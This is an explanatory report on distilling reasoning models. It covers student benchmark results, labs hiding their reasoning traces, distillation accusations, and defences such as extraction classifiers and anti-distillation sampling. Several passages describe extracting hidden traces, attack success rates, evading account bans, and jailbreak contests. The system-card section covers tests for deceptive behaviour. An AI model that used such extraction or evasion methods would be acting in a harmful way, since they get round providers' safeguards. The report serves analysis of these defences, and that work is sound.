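DeepSeek fine-tuned its six distilled models on R1's 800,000 samples, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. It reported their scores in January 2025.

| Starting model | AIME 2024 | MATH (500 problems) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
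| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |

The 32-billion-parameter student came within about seven points of R1 on AIME with a twentieth of the parameters. The smallest student scored less than half of what R1 did on AIME and GPQA Diamond, but came within 14 points of it on MATH, which has easier problems.

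For comparison, DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning without any of R1's traces, a run that other groups later tried to match. After more than 10,000 steps, that model scored 47.0% on AIME and 55.0% on GPQA Diamond, well below the distilled version on both. It had generated over five million answers during training, at 512 per step, while the distilled version was trained on 800,000 chosen examples.

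This is probably because reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already manages to do occasionally. A small model that never tries a useful approach never earns a reward for it, but it can learn the approach directly from a trace. The clearest example is Llama-3.1-8B, which scored only 0.2% on AIME after Zeng and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning, while DeepSeek's distilled version scored 50.4%. DeepSeek used about a hundred times as many examples, so the comparison isn't a fair test of the two methods.

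DeepSeek's comparison leaves out the work of training the teacher, R1, which had to happen before anyone could distil it. DeepSeek itself concluded that going beyond the best existing models might still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Its reinforcement-learning run also wasn't the best possible, since ByteDance's team later reached 50% with the same base model, but that is still more than 20 points below the distilled student.

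### How few examples are enough?

Outside groups soon found that they needed far fewer than 800,000 examples. The three student models below all started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which scored between 17% and 27% on AIME in the groups' own tests.

| Student | Teacher | Examples | Training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | 8 H100s for 19 hours, about $450 | 43.3% |
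| s1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 16 H100s for 26 minutes, about $20 | 50.0% |
| OpenThinker-32B | R1 | 114,000 | 32 H100s for 90 hours, about $8,600 | 66.0% |

The $450 figure comes from the Sky-T1 team at Berkeley. The other two costs are calculated at the same rate, about $3 per processor per hour. None of the three includes the cost of training the teacher or generating its traces.

A team at UC Berkeley released Sky-T1 on 10 January 2025, ten days before R1. Alibaba's QwQ had shown its full reasoning since November, so the team could collect its traces, have GPT-4o-mini tidy them, and train Sky-T1 on the result. This let them match o1-preview on AIME for $450 before any lab had published a recipe for such a model.

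For s1, researchers mostly at Stanford started with 59,000 problems and chose 1,000 that were hard, varied and cleanly written. Training on those 1,000 gave a score of 50.0% on the 30-problem exam, compared with 36.7% for a random thousand from the same pool. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, or one more correct answer, and took more than 50 times as much computing. The researchers also made the student trained on the chosen 1,000 think for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, which raised its score from 50.0% to 56.7%.

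A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics, so the student had probably already learned most of what it needed, and the traces taught it to work at length and check its work before answering. If so, the first examples should help most and later ones less and less, and the results roughly fit that pattern. A thousand examples added at least 23 points to Qwen's score. DeepSeek's student, trained on 800 times as many, scored about 23 points higher still, although it had a different teacher and started from Qwen's base version.

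OpenThoughts, the project behind OpenThinker, studied which reasoning traces work best for training other models. By June 2025 it had built a set of 1.2 million examples. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on them scored 53% on the 2025 AIME, about 15 points above DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. The project also found that QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, even though R1 scored higher on the tests.

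*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) goes further and reports that a teacher with 7 billion parameters produced better students than far larger models did. Sakana AI, which built the teacher, gave it both the question and the correct answer. The teacher could be small because it only had to explain how to get from one to the other. The method needs problems with known answers, which are plentiful in textbooks and old exams.

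### Learning from o1 without its traces

OpenAI had tried to prevent this kind of copying by hiding o1's traces. Less than three months after o1-preview's launch, the Shanghai Jiao Tong group published "O1 Replication Journey, Part 2", which describes training a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on tens of thousands of examples obtained from o1. These examples can only have contained text that o1 wrote for its users, since OpenAI hid the raw reasoning. The group reported that the trained model slightly outscored o1-preview on AIME.

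Clubic's *Privée de puces NVIDIA, la Chine fait travailler ChatGPT et Claude*, based on a Reuters investigation, probably describes another part of the same work. Researchers at the university chose about 5,000 of o1's answers, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Qwen2.5-72B.

Two things probably made o1's visible text useful. OpenAI had trained o1 to repeat helpful ideas from its reasoning in the answer, so the answers contained a good deal of working. The student model was also large and already good at mathematics, so it may have needed little more than a demonstration. The experiment didn't measure how much better the student would have done with the real traces, because the group didn't have them.

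### How much do summaries leave out?

Zhang and colleagues could make that comparison because one of their teachers was R1, whose traces are public. Another teacher was GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model that gives only an answer and a summary of its reasoning. They trained two students, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on about 10,000 examples of each kind. Some students learned from reconstructed reasoning, which a separate program wrote to fit the teacher's visible output. That program had learned to do this from the traces of either R1 itself or a much weaker model.

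The table gives the students' scores on MATH500, the 500-problem version of MATH.

| Training text | Llama, taught by R1 | Qwen, taught by R1 | Llama, taught by GPT-5.4 mini | Qwen, taught by GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 42.1% | 71.2% | 42.1% | 71.2% |
| Answers | 44.0% | 61.0% | 13.0% | 68.4% |
| Summaries and answers | 45.8% | 63.0% | 16.4% | 19.8% |
| Reconstruction learned from the weak model | 50.2% | 71.8% | 48.3% | 73.2% |
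| Reconstruction learned from R1 | 59.2% | 74.4% | 52.4% | 76.0% |
| The teacher's real traces | 59.6% | 72.2% | Hidden | Hidden |

Zhang and colleagues report in their introduction that Llama scored 52.4% after training on reconstructions of GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning, and 16.4% after training on that model's summaries and answers. Llama scored 42.1% before either kind of training, so the reconstructions raised its score by about 10 points, while the summaries and answers lowered it by about 26. The 36-point gap therefore overstates how much reconstruction helped.

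GPT-5.4 mini's summaries seem to have been especially harmful. When R1 was the teacher, Llama improved slightly after training on summaries written by another model. But after Qwen trained on GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers, its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 28.9% to zero. The students probably learned to imitate a style that stopped them from giving usable answers, since a lack of detail in the training text wouldn't make a model forget how to program. One summary that Zhang and colleagues print contains an announcement of each step of a vector problem and a stated wish to be clear, but none of the calculations.

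Llama scored 59.6% when trained on R1's own traces, which anyone can generate. It scored lower with every reconstruction of GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning, so a developer training Llama had nothing to gain from the closed model. Qwen did better with the reconstructions, scoring 76.0% compared with 72.2% on R1's traces. Zhang and colleagues note that R1 is about as strong as GPT-5.4 mini, and expect reconstruction to help most when the closed teacher is much better than any open one. They did not test that case with a strong open model as the alternative teacher.

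The best estimate of how much a student loses when traces are hidden comes from the experiments in which R1 was the teacher and the weak model reconstructed the traces. On MATH500, reconstruction closed about a third of the gap between summaries and real traces for Llama and nearly all of it for Qwen. MATH500 is a poor test for Qwen, however, because even R1's real traces raised its score by only one point, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that Alibaba had already optimised the model for it. On JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian university entrance exam, Qwen scored 24.0% with summaries, 36.3% with reconstructions and 43.7% with real traces, so reconstruction closed a little over 60% of the gap.

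A good summary would probably leave out less, but even one meant for teaching cuts some material that helps the student. Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) took about 283,000 correct traces from each of two open-weight teachers and had other models compress them to between 8.6% and 21.0% of their original length. Student models learned from the compressed traces two to nearly eight times as fast, and their answers were 3 to 19 times shorter. But the full traces produced the most accurate students for both teachers and at every student size.

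### OpenAI's own experiment

OpenAI published a study of the same question, *Combatting adversarial distillation*, on 20 November 2026. It tested how much additional cybersecurity skill a teacher's exact reasoning traces would transfer to a student model. The paper reports that every training run began with the same pretrained student. One version learned from the final responses, reasoning summaries and tool use that users normally see, and the other also learned from the exact traces.

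OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the student with exact traces usually did better after fine-tuning. After further training, it led only with the largest amount of computing tested and fell behind the other student with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* identifies the further training as reinforcement learning and says that the advantage "persisted at higher inference budgets". This fits OKDIARIO's account but omits that the student fell behind at lower budgets. Neither article gives scores, so they don't show how large the lead was.

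If these reports are accurate, hiding the traces made less difference here than in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. OpenAI's ordinary student had access to the teacher's tool calls and their results, which contain much of the solution in programming or security work but have no equivalent in mathematics. Reinforcement learning should also reduce the difference, since it lets a student develop some of the reasoning it wasn't shown.

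The student trained on exact traces may have lost at lower token budgets because it had learned to write too much. Griot and colleagues' students wrote much longer answers after training on full traces, and a model that needs 20,000 tokens to finish does badly if it has to stop at 5,000. This is a guess, but it would explain why the same student won when it had a larger budget.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in keeping its traces private, and OKDIARIO reports that the company took the results as a sign that protecting traces can limit the spread of hacking skills. The results support this for a copier that only fine-tunes its student model, or that can afford a lot of computing each time the model answers. They support it less for a rival that adds its own reinforcement learning and wants a cheap product, because that rival may do just as well with the summaries.

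### What the student doesn't get

Some student models learn far more than others from the same traces. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, R1's real traces raised Qwen's JEEBench score by about 15 points and Llama's by 7. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen improved by about four points while Llama fell from 13.1% to 9.8%. The Sky-T1 team also trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on its data and saw only modest gains. DeepSeek achieved much larger gains with small models, but it used nearly 50 times as many examples as Sky-T1.

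More data helps a student model up to a point. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its briefing *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that a student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer can collect and how much compute is available for training. Zhang and colleagues found that, with GPT-5.4 mini as the teacher, Qwen's score on MATH500 rose from 67.0% with 5,000 outputs to 80.8% with 15,000.

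It is hard to say how much of a student's ability comes from its teacher, because the student may have learned from other models before distillation began. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that some of the web pages used to train V3-Base contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which may have passed on some of those models' knowledge indirectly. DeepSeek says it did not add such text on purpose. Other base models trained on recent web pages, including the Qwen models in most of these experiments, have probably absorbed similar material.

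Distillation can also produce a student without the teacher's safeguards, which the Frontier Model Forum considers its main danger. And it doesn't give the student's developer the training method needed to make the next model better than the teacher. The traces show what the teacher writes after training, but not which answers earned a reward, how many problems it was trained on or which experiments failed. Zhang and colleagues can't tell whether their reconstructions resemble GPT-5.4 mini's actual reasoning, yet students learned from them. Those students' developers would have learned nothing reliable about how GPT-5.4 mini reasons or how OpenAI trained it.

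Some developers regard this as a reason not to distil. The Shanghai group, despite its success with o1, warned that student models would be limited by their teachers and that researchers might stop learning to solve basic problems themselves. Zhu Wenjia, who leads post-training work at ByteDance, made a similar argument in a December 2026 speech about the company's refusal to distil. IT之家's *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏”* (2026) reproduces the speech. Adding a few trillion tokens of good distilled data quickly makes a model much stronger, he said, but then the team can't tell whether its own pretraining was any good. He also expected traces to become less useful as models do more of their thinking in forms that people can't read. Zhu was defending a company policy that had drawbacks, and he admitted that ByteDance was clearly behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

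Most developers seem willing to accept the drawbacks. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* calls distillation an industry standard and says that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open-weight models. Even AI2, which has published its full recipe, distils its OLMo models from a mix of open and closed models.

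## Does hiding the traces stop rivals from copying the model?

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning in September 2024 partly so that competitors couldn't train on it. Two months later, DeepSeek began showing its model's reasoning in full. Google and Anthropic started out closer to DeepSeek's policy but have since moved towards hiding the reasoning.

### What each lab shows

OpenAI had shown o1's users only summaries of its reasoning, but R1 showed its traces, and they became very popular. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, an Asimov's Addendum essay from the time of OpenAI's o3, reports that this popularity put pressure on Western developers to show their own models' traces. On 6 February 2025, 17 days after R1's release, OpenAI started giving ChatGPT users a much fuller account of o3-mini's reasoning. That account was still rewritten, so a rival who collected it would not have had the raw trace.

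xAI made a similar compromise with Grok 3 the same month. It displayed the model's reasoning but obscured parts of it, which Elon Musk said was to prevent distillation. Google, which had shown Gemini's raw reasoning at launch, later removed it from its API and, in May 2025, replaced it with summaries in AI Studio, its website for developers.

Anthropic showed Claude's reasoning when it launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and Asimov's Addendum called its policy the most transparent. By September 2026 Anthropic had switched to summaries, which are harder to use for training other models, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). DeepSeek had little reason to do the same for R1, because anyone can run the published weights and read everything the model writes.

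Much of the harm from hiding traces falls on customers, as Willison complained when o1 launched. Asimov's Addendum adds that outsiders had no tools to check whether a summary matched the full trace. The essay proposes that businesses using AI for critical work get full traces, safety researchers get enough data to test their methods, and regulators get auditable records.

Copiers can also use this kind of access. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that they most often exploited accounts for education, security research and start-ups. The company responded by tightening its checks on all three, which also makes access harder for honest researchers.

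### What an accusation has to prove

To show that a rival copied its model, a lab has to prove that the rival tried to extract material from it, succeeded, and trained a model on the result. The lab can find the attempts in its own records and can usually see what its model replied. But the training happens on the rival's computers, so proving it would take the training data, a witness, or a feature of the finished model that has no other plausible source.

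| Accusation | Attempts | Material obtained | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI against DeepSeek over R1, January 2025 | Suspected | No public evidence | Denied and unproven |
| OpenAI's memo on DeepSeek, February 2026 | Described | Alleged | Alleged |
| Anthropic against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, February 2026 | Described and counted | Over 16 million exchanges; amount of useful reasoning not given | Inferred from timing and content |
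| White House against Moonshot over Kimi K3, July 2026 | Alleged | Alleged | Alleged and denied |
| Anthropic against seven Chinese labs, September 2026 | Described and counted | Well over 151 million exchanges; extracted reasoning alleged | Alleged |
| OpenAI against people associated with Moonshot, September 2026 | 16,000 requests in two days | Not stated | Not shown |

All the counts come from the companies making the accusations.

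### OpenAI against DeepSeek

Shortly after R1's launch, OpenAI opened an investigation with Microsoft because it suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

According to Scientific American, DeepSeek told *Nature*'s referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the rebuttal as convincing as any publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall, the referee from Hugging Face, said he couldn't be completely sure, but that other labs' replications suggested DeepSeek's training method worked well enough without OpenAI's examples.

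Tunstall's argument shows that DeepSeek could have managed without copying, but not that it did. The replications also used much smaller models, so they are stronger evidence that the method works than that DeepSeek built R1 that way. Still, OpenAI has published nothing that contradicts the denial.

OpenAI made a broader accusation on 12 February 2026, in a memo to the US House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs' capabilities, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. According to Just Security, OpenAI also said in the memo that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs from American models automatically and found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

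OpenAI also says in the memo that, over the previous year, Chinese companies had moved beyond extracting reasoning traces to combining synthetic data, large-scale cleaning and a form of training on preferences. If OpenAI is right, hiding the traces would not have prevented these other uses of its models. But this part of the memo covers the period after R1's release, so it doesn't help settle how DeepSeek trained R1.

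### What Anthropic found in its records

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of running "industrial-scale campaigns" against Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. That averages about 690 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach.

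Anthropic said it had linked the campaigns to the companies through internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms that saw the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax before the company released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new version within 24 hours. If Anthropic's description is accurate, this is good evidence that someone wanted Claude's newest abilities. The post doesn't include the underlying records, but Anthropic says it has shared technical indicators with other labs, cloud providers and authorities.

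DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, but a small number can be enough. OpenThinker-32B was trained on only 114,000 examples. The content of the exchanges matters more than their number. Anthropic says that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade responses as a reward model for reinforcement learning. Reasoning written after the fact may not match Claude's original trace, but it can still train another model, as Zhang and colleagues' reconstructions did. Grades are useful to a rival even when the grader's reasoning is hidden.

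Anthropic gave much larger numbers in its next report, published on 10 September. It accused seven Chinese labs and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, according to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Those exchanges came from just over 3,500 accounts, an average of roughly 43,000 each. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that Anthropic linked the accounts because they all used the same fixed prompt to draw out Claude's reasoning. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

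The report also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing their own customers' questions to Claude. Moonshot relayed nearly 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Customers' real questions make good training material and look much more like ordinary use than a batch of mathematics problems. The relayed questions also contained private information, which ended up on Anthropic's servers.

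Anthropic went further than before and said that Moonshot had extracted Claude's reasoning to use as training data. Anthropic can see the relayed requests and Claude's replies in its own records, but it can only infer what Moonshot did with the replies, unless it also has evidence from inside Moonshot.

Two days before Anthropic's report, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued an alert naming six Chinese firms. Exame reports that the agencies accused the firms of systematically mining American models since 2024. The alert makes the general pattern more believable, but the agencies may have relied partly on what the labs told them.

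### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in mid-July 2026. Within days Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology policy director, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model while developing it. He also said Moonshot had built a platform for large-scale distillation that could switch between ways of accessing American models to avoid detection, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*.

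Moonshot's head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, denied that K3 was a distilled replica of existing models and said its improvement came from original changes to its architecture (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). The same article says that Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and had attacked K3's release on other grounds, acknowledged that distillation could not explain its performance. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models. Other researchers pointed to the lack of evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

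Moonshot's defence only partly addresses the accusation, because a company can design a new architecture, train it from scratch and still use Claude's outputs in the later stages of training. Huang's statement is a much better answer to the charge that K3 is a mere copy than to the charge that some of its training data came from Claude.

Some of the public evidence came from K3's own responses. The Insider describes a widely shared screenshot in which K3's response identified the model as Claude. It also describes an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research, who found that a significant share of K3's responses did the same. This suggests that K3's training data included text written by Claude, but that text could have come from the web, where people post a great deal of it.

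According to The Indian Express, researchers from the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute, MATS Research and the security company Snyk showed in 2026 that they could recover hidden traces from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The three companies then changed their systems. The researchers also asked several models 90 questions. For certain prompts, K3's output was strikingly similar to the hidden traces of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The output of a DeepSeek model and of Inkling, an open model from the American company Thinking Machines, showed no such similarity to Claude's traces.

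The comparison with Inkling and DeepSeek weakens one innocent explanation, that all reasoning models end up sounding alike. But the researchers wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation". Moonshot might have bought transcripts from a data vendor, or trained on text from another model that had learned from Claude. The DeepSeek result also doesn't rule out that DeepSeek used Claude. If it used Claude mainly as a grader, its model could have improved without picking up Claude's way of writing.

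Hiding traces also makes copying harder to prove in public. Outsiders had to recover Claude's hidden traces before they could test whether K3's resembled them.

### The July campaign against OpenAI

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes attempts to extract reasoning, which began in the first week of July. The Tribune reports that OpenAI counted 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, found related activity among more than 15,000 users, and had stopped it by 28 July. OpenAI attributed "a core cluster" to individuals associated with Moonshot but was unsure whether everyone involved was working together. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the attribution.

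OpenAI also said the attempts were "not necessarily successful". It gave no success rate and did not say how many of the users were connected to Moonshot, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. If almost none of the requests worked, the operators got very few traces. If one in ten worked, they got more than the thousand used for s1, and if all of them worked, they got nearly as many as the Berkeley team used to train Sky-T1.

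Moonshot had released K3 about a week before the busiest two days, so the requests made on those days could only have contributed to a later model.

### Making traces less useful to copy

Some researchers have looked for ways to show users a model's reasoning while making it less useful as training data. One approach is to have a model rewrite each trace before the user sees it. In a published test, student models trained on rewritten traces lost up to 61.3% of their accuracy. That is the largest effect reported, so it is a poor guide to how well rewriting works against a typical student. Rewriting also adds computation to every answer, and the user reads text that the model didn't use to reach its conclusion.

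Another approach changes how the model chooses its words. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, describe an earlier method called antidistillation sampling. As the teacher writes, a small stand-in student estimates which words would help a copier least, and the method steers the teacher towards those that still make sense. Running the stand-in adds computation throughout the answer. The method can also make the traces less useful to customers. Dao and colleagues found some that switched language partway through or contained meaningless fragments, even though the final answer was right.

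Dao and colleagues' own method does most of this work in advance. They attach a small network, called an adapter, to a finished teacher model and train only the adapter. During training, they temporarily push a stand-in student in the direction that makes it worse at imitating the teacher, and look at which words it then favours. The adapter learns to move the teacher towards those words, while other parts of the training keep it close to its original behaviour. When the teacher is in use, the score for each possible next word is

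$$z_t^{(\delta)}=\tilde z_t+\delta A_\theta(h_t)$$

Here $\tilde z_t$ is the teacher's original score, $h_t$ is its internal state, $A_\theta$ is the adapter's correction, and $\delta$, which ranges from 0 to 1, sets the strength of the defence. In an invented example, the teacher could continue with "So", which has an original score of 2.0 and a correction of −0.6, or "Then", which has an original score of 1.9 and a correction of +0.6.

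| Strength δ | Score for "So" | Score for "Then" | Probability of "So" | Probability of "Then" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 52% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 38% | 62% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 25% | 75% |

The sentence reads well either way, but a student model that copies many such choices learns from a distorted version of the teacher. Dao and colleagues report that the method substantially reduced imitation and barely changed the teacher's performance.

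The defense is aimed at rivals that train a student model to predict the teacher's text word by word. It wasn't designed for rivals that use the teacher to grade their own model's answers, which Anthropic says it has already seen. A rival could also have another model paraphrase the traces before training, which might remove some of the distortion.

### Blocking extraction and closing accounts

Labs that hide their traces also have to stop people from extracting them. OpenAI trains its models to recognise and refuse extraction attempts, and runs classifiers on inputs and outputs. In November 2026, it reported results from an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover reasoning that the model had produced for an earlier prompt. They succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones.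 For reasoning produced in answer to the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to OKDIARIO.

A fall in the success rate from 54% to 0.2% would raise the number of attempts needed to collect 1,000 traces from about 1,850 to 500,000. The attacker would then need far more accounts and would be much easier to notice. This calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of working, which probably overstates the protection, because someone who found one reliable attack could repeat it until OpenAI noticed.

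The figures are also OpenAI's own. The company chose the attacks, which came from six attacker models, and no outside group has confirmed the result. OpenAI compared two versions of the model as well as two sets of safeguards, so the test can't show how much the model change and the new safeguards each contributed. A full assessment of the drawbacks would need to include how often the new safeguards block customers who only want an explanation.

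Closing accounts is the other main defence. OKDIARIO reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and that the pace rose sharply over the summer of 2026. But copiers can replace their accounts quickly. Anthropic described a single reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced them as they were banned. The reseller also mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, so that the distillation was harder to detect.

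Rivals can avoid these defences by buying conversation logs. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have bought them from third parties with legitimate accounts, and Anthropic accused SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, of training on Claude transcripts from vendors. In such cases, the provider has no suspicious request to block. The buyer gets whatever the customer saw, which for a closed model means answers, tool use and perhaps a summary of the reasoning.

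Hiding traces therefore seems to make copying slower and less complete without stopping it. The best evidence that it helps comes from the experiments in which student models learned more from real traces than from summaries or reconstructions. The scale of the reported campaigns is further evidence, because rivals probably wouldn't go to so much trouble for text they didn't value. But OpenAI and Anthropic describe rivals that kept finding uses for what remained visible.

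### Should anyone stop it?

The Frontier Model Forum published its position on distillation on 23 February 2026, the same day as Anthropic's first accusations. It supports distillation within a company, or from an open model whose licence allows it, and calls this "authorized". It says adversarial distillation often breaks a developer's terms of use. The Forum acknowledges that every technique it lists also has harmless uses, which makes detection difficult. For example, a teacher and someone building a training set might both ask for worked reasoning on hard science problems. According to The Insider, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began using the Forum in April to share data about copying attempts.

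The White House makes a similar distinction. Kratsios's July 2026 statement about K3 praised legitimate distillation for making small, efficient models possible, but condemned "large-scale, covert industrial distillation aimed at stealing proprietary U.S. technology", according to Nextgov's *White House accuses Chinese AI developer of IP theft* (2026). His memo in April had named China among the foreign actors running distillation campaigns, as ASIS International reports. By September, CISA had advised American developers on how to detect and prevent attacks. Tom's Hardware reported that month that there had been efforts in Congress to sanction companies caught distilling maliciously, but no official proposal. China rejected the allegations and promised "countermeasures" if the United States used the allegations to contain China's AI industry.

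Anthropic argues that people are wrong to take Chinese labs' rapid progress as proof that export controls on advanced chips don't work, because the progress depends "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. Supporting this argument requires evidence of how much the Chinese models improved through copying, which a count of exchanges doesn't provide and nobody has published. The DeepSeek and Moonshot papers also describe methods that would have helped those companies without any access to Claude. Anthropic's further point, that large-scale distillation itself needs advanced chips, is easier to accept, because a lab that copies another model's outputs still has to train its own model on them.

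Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended distillation in a blog post quoted by The Indian Express. He called it "an important principle of how the open source ecosystem works" and warned that restrictions would put the United States at a disadvantage. Meta has an interest in the outcome because it has released open-weight models for years, and the closed labs on the other side have an interest too.

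Critics also accuse the closed labs of a double standard. Computer Weekly reports that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books, and that OpenAI faced a dozen copyright cases in New York. Anthropic had told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that training on copyrighted works was a lawful, transformative use. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how their conduct differed from the Chinese firms', and none replied before publication.

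The labs could answer that a customer who opens an account agrees to the lab's terms, whereas an author and an AI company usually have no agreement. They would also be right to object to the use of thousands of false identities. But both objections are about how the copiers got the text. They don't explain why training on a model's outputs should be wrong when training on an author's book is acceptable.

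Rules against distillation would also be hard to enforce once a copied model's weights are public. Tom's Hardware repeats a South China Morning Post report that Thinking Machines used several models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for Inkling. If Anthropic is right about Moonshot, a company that trains on output from one of Moonshot's open models could gain some of Claude's abilities without opening a Claude account or breaking Anthropic's terms.

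## What safety documentation came with each reasoning model?

Labs hide reasoning traces to stop rivals from copying their models, but this can also keep outside safety testers from seeing the traces. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, examined o1 before its release in December 2024 without seeing its hidden reasoning. OpenAI reported this in o1's system card, the developer's account of a model's safety tests, risks and safeguards.

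System cards have no standard format. The table compares what OpenAI and DeepSeek published about o1, R1 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of 2026. For o1, it uses the card for the full model rather than the earlier o1-preview card from September 2024.

| Point | o1, December 2024 | R1 preprint, January 2025 | R1 in *Nature*, September 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
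| Timing | Day of release | Day of release | 240 days after release | Day of release, with later corrections |
| Dangerous capabilities | Hacking, weapons, persuasion, autonomy | No tests | No tests | Hacking, biology and chemistry, AI self-improvement |
| Jailbreaks | Four test sets and a public contest | No tests | 2,232 attack templates | Fixed and adaptive attacks |
| Deceptive behaviour | Scan of traces; Apollo's tests | No tests | No tests | Several new tests; Apollo's tests |
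| Outside testers | Apollo, METR, Gray Swan and others | None reported | Some scores from Stanford's HELM project | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo, Gray Swan |
| Testers' view of the reasoning | None for Apollo | Traces public | Traces public | Two of Apollo's three days; also the UK institute |
| Safeguards | Refusal training, classifiers, monitoring | Harmlessness reward | The same, plus a filter on DeepSeek's own service | Refusal training, classifiers, monitoring of all tool use |
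| Training method | General description | Recipe | Fuller recipe | General description |

### The o1 system card

OpenAI assessed o1 under its Preparedness Framework, a policy that then sorted risks into four levels: low, medium, high and critical. OpenAI rated the model medium for persuasion and for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and low for hacking and for acting autonomously. The policy allowed OpenAI to release a model only if it rated medium or lower after safety measures, so o1 was at the limit in two categories.

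OpenAI based the hacking rating on capture-the-flag contests, in which the model must break into a deliberately weak system and retrieve hidden text. With 12 attempts at each task, o1 solved 46% of the high-school challenges, 13% of the college ones and 13% of the professional ones. o1-preview had done better on all three. OpenAI attributed this largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions, which shows how much such scores depend on how well testers can draw out a model's abilities. OpenAI called its results a lower bound on what the model could do.

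In OpenAI's own tests, o1 was much better than GPT-4o at resisting known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. But in a contest organised with the security company Gray Swan, 6% of attempts to get harmful text out of o1 succeeded, compared with about 3.5% for GPT-4o. OpenAI attributed the difference to o1 giving longer and more detailed answers once its refusals had been bypassed.

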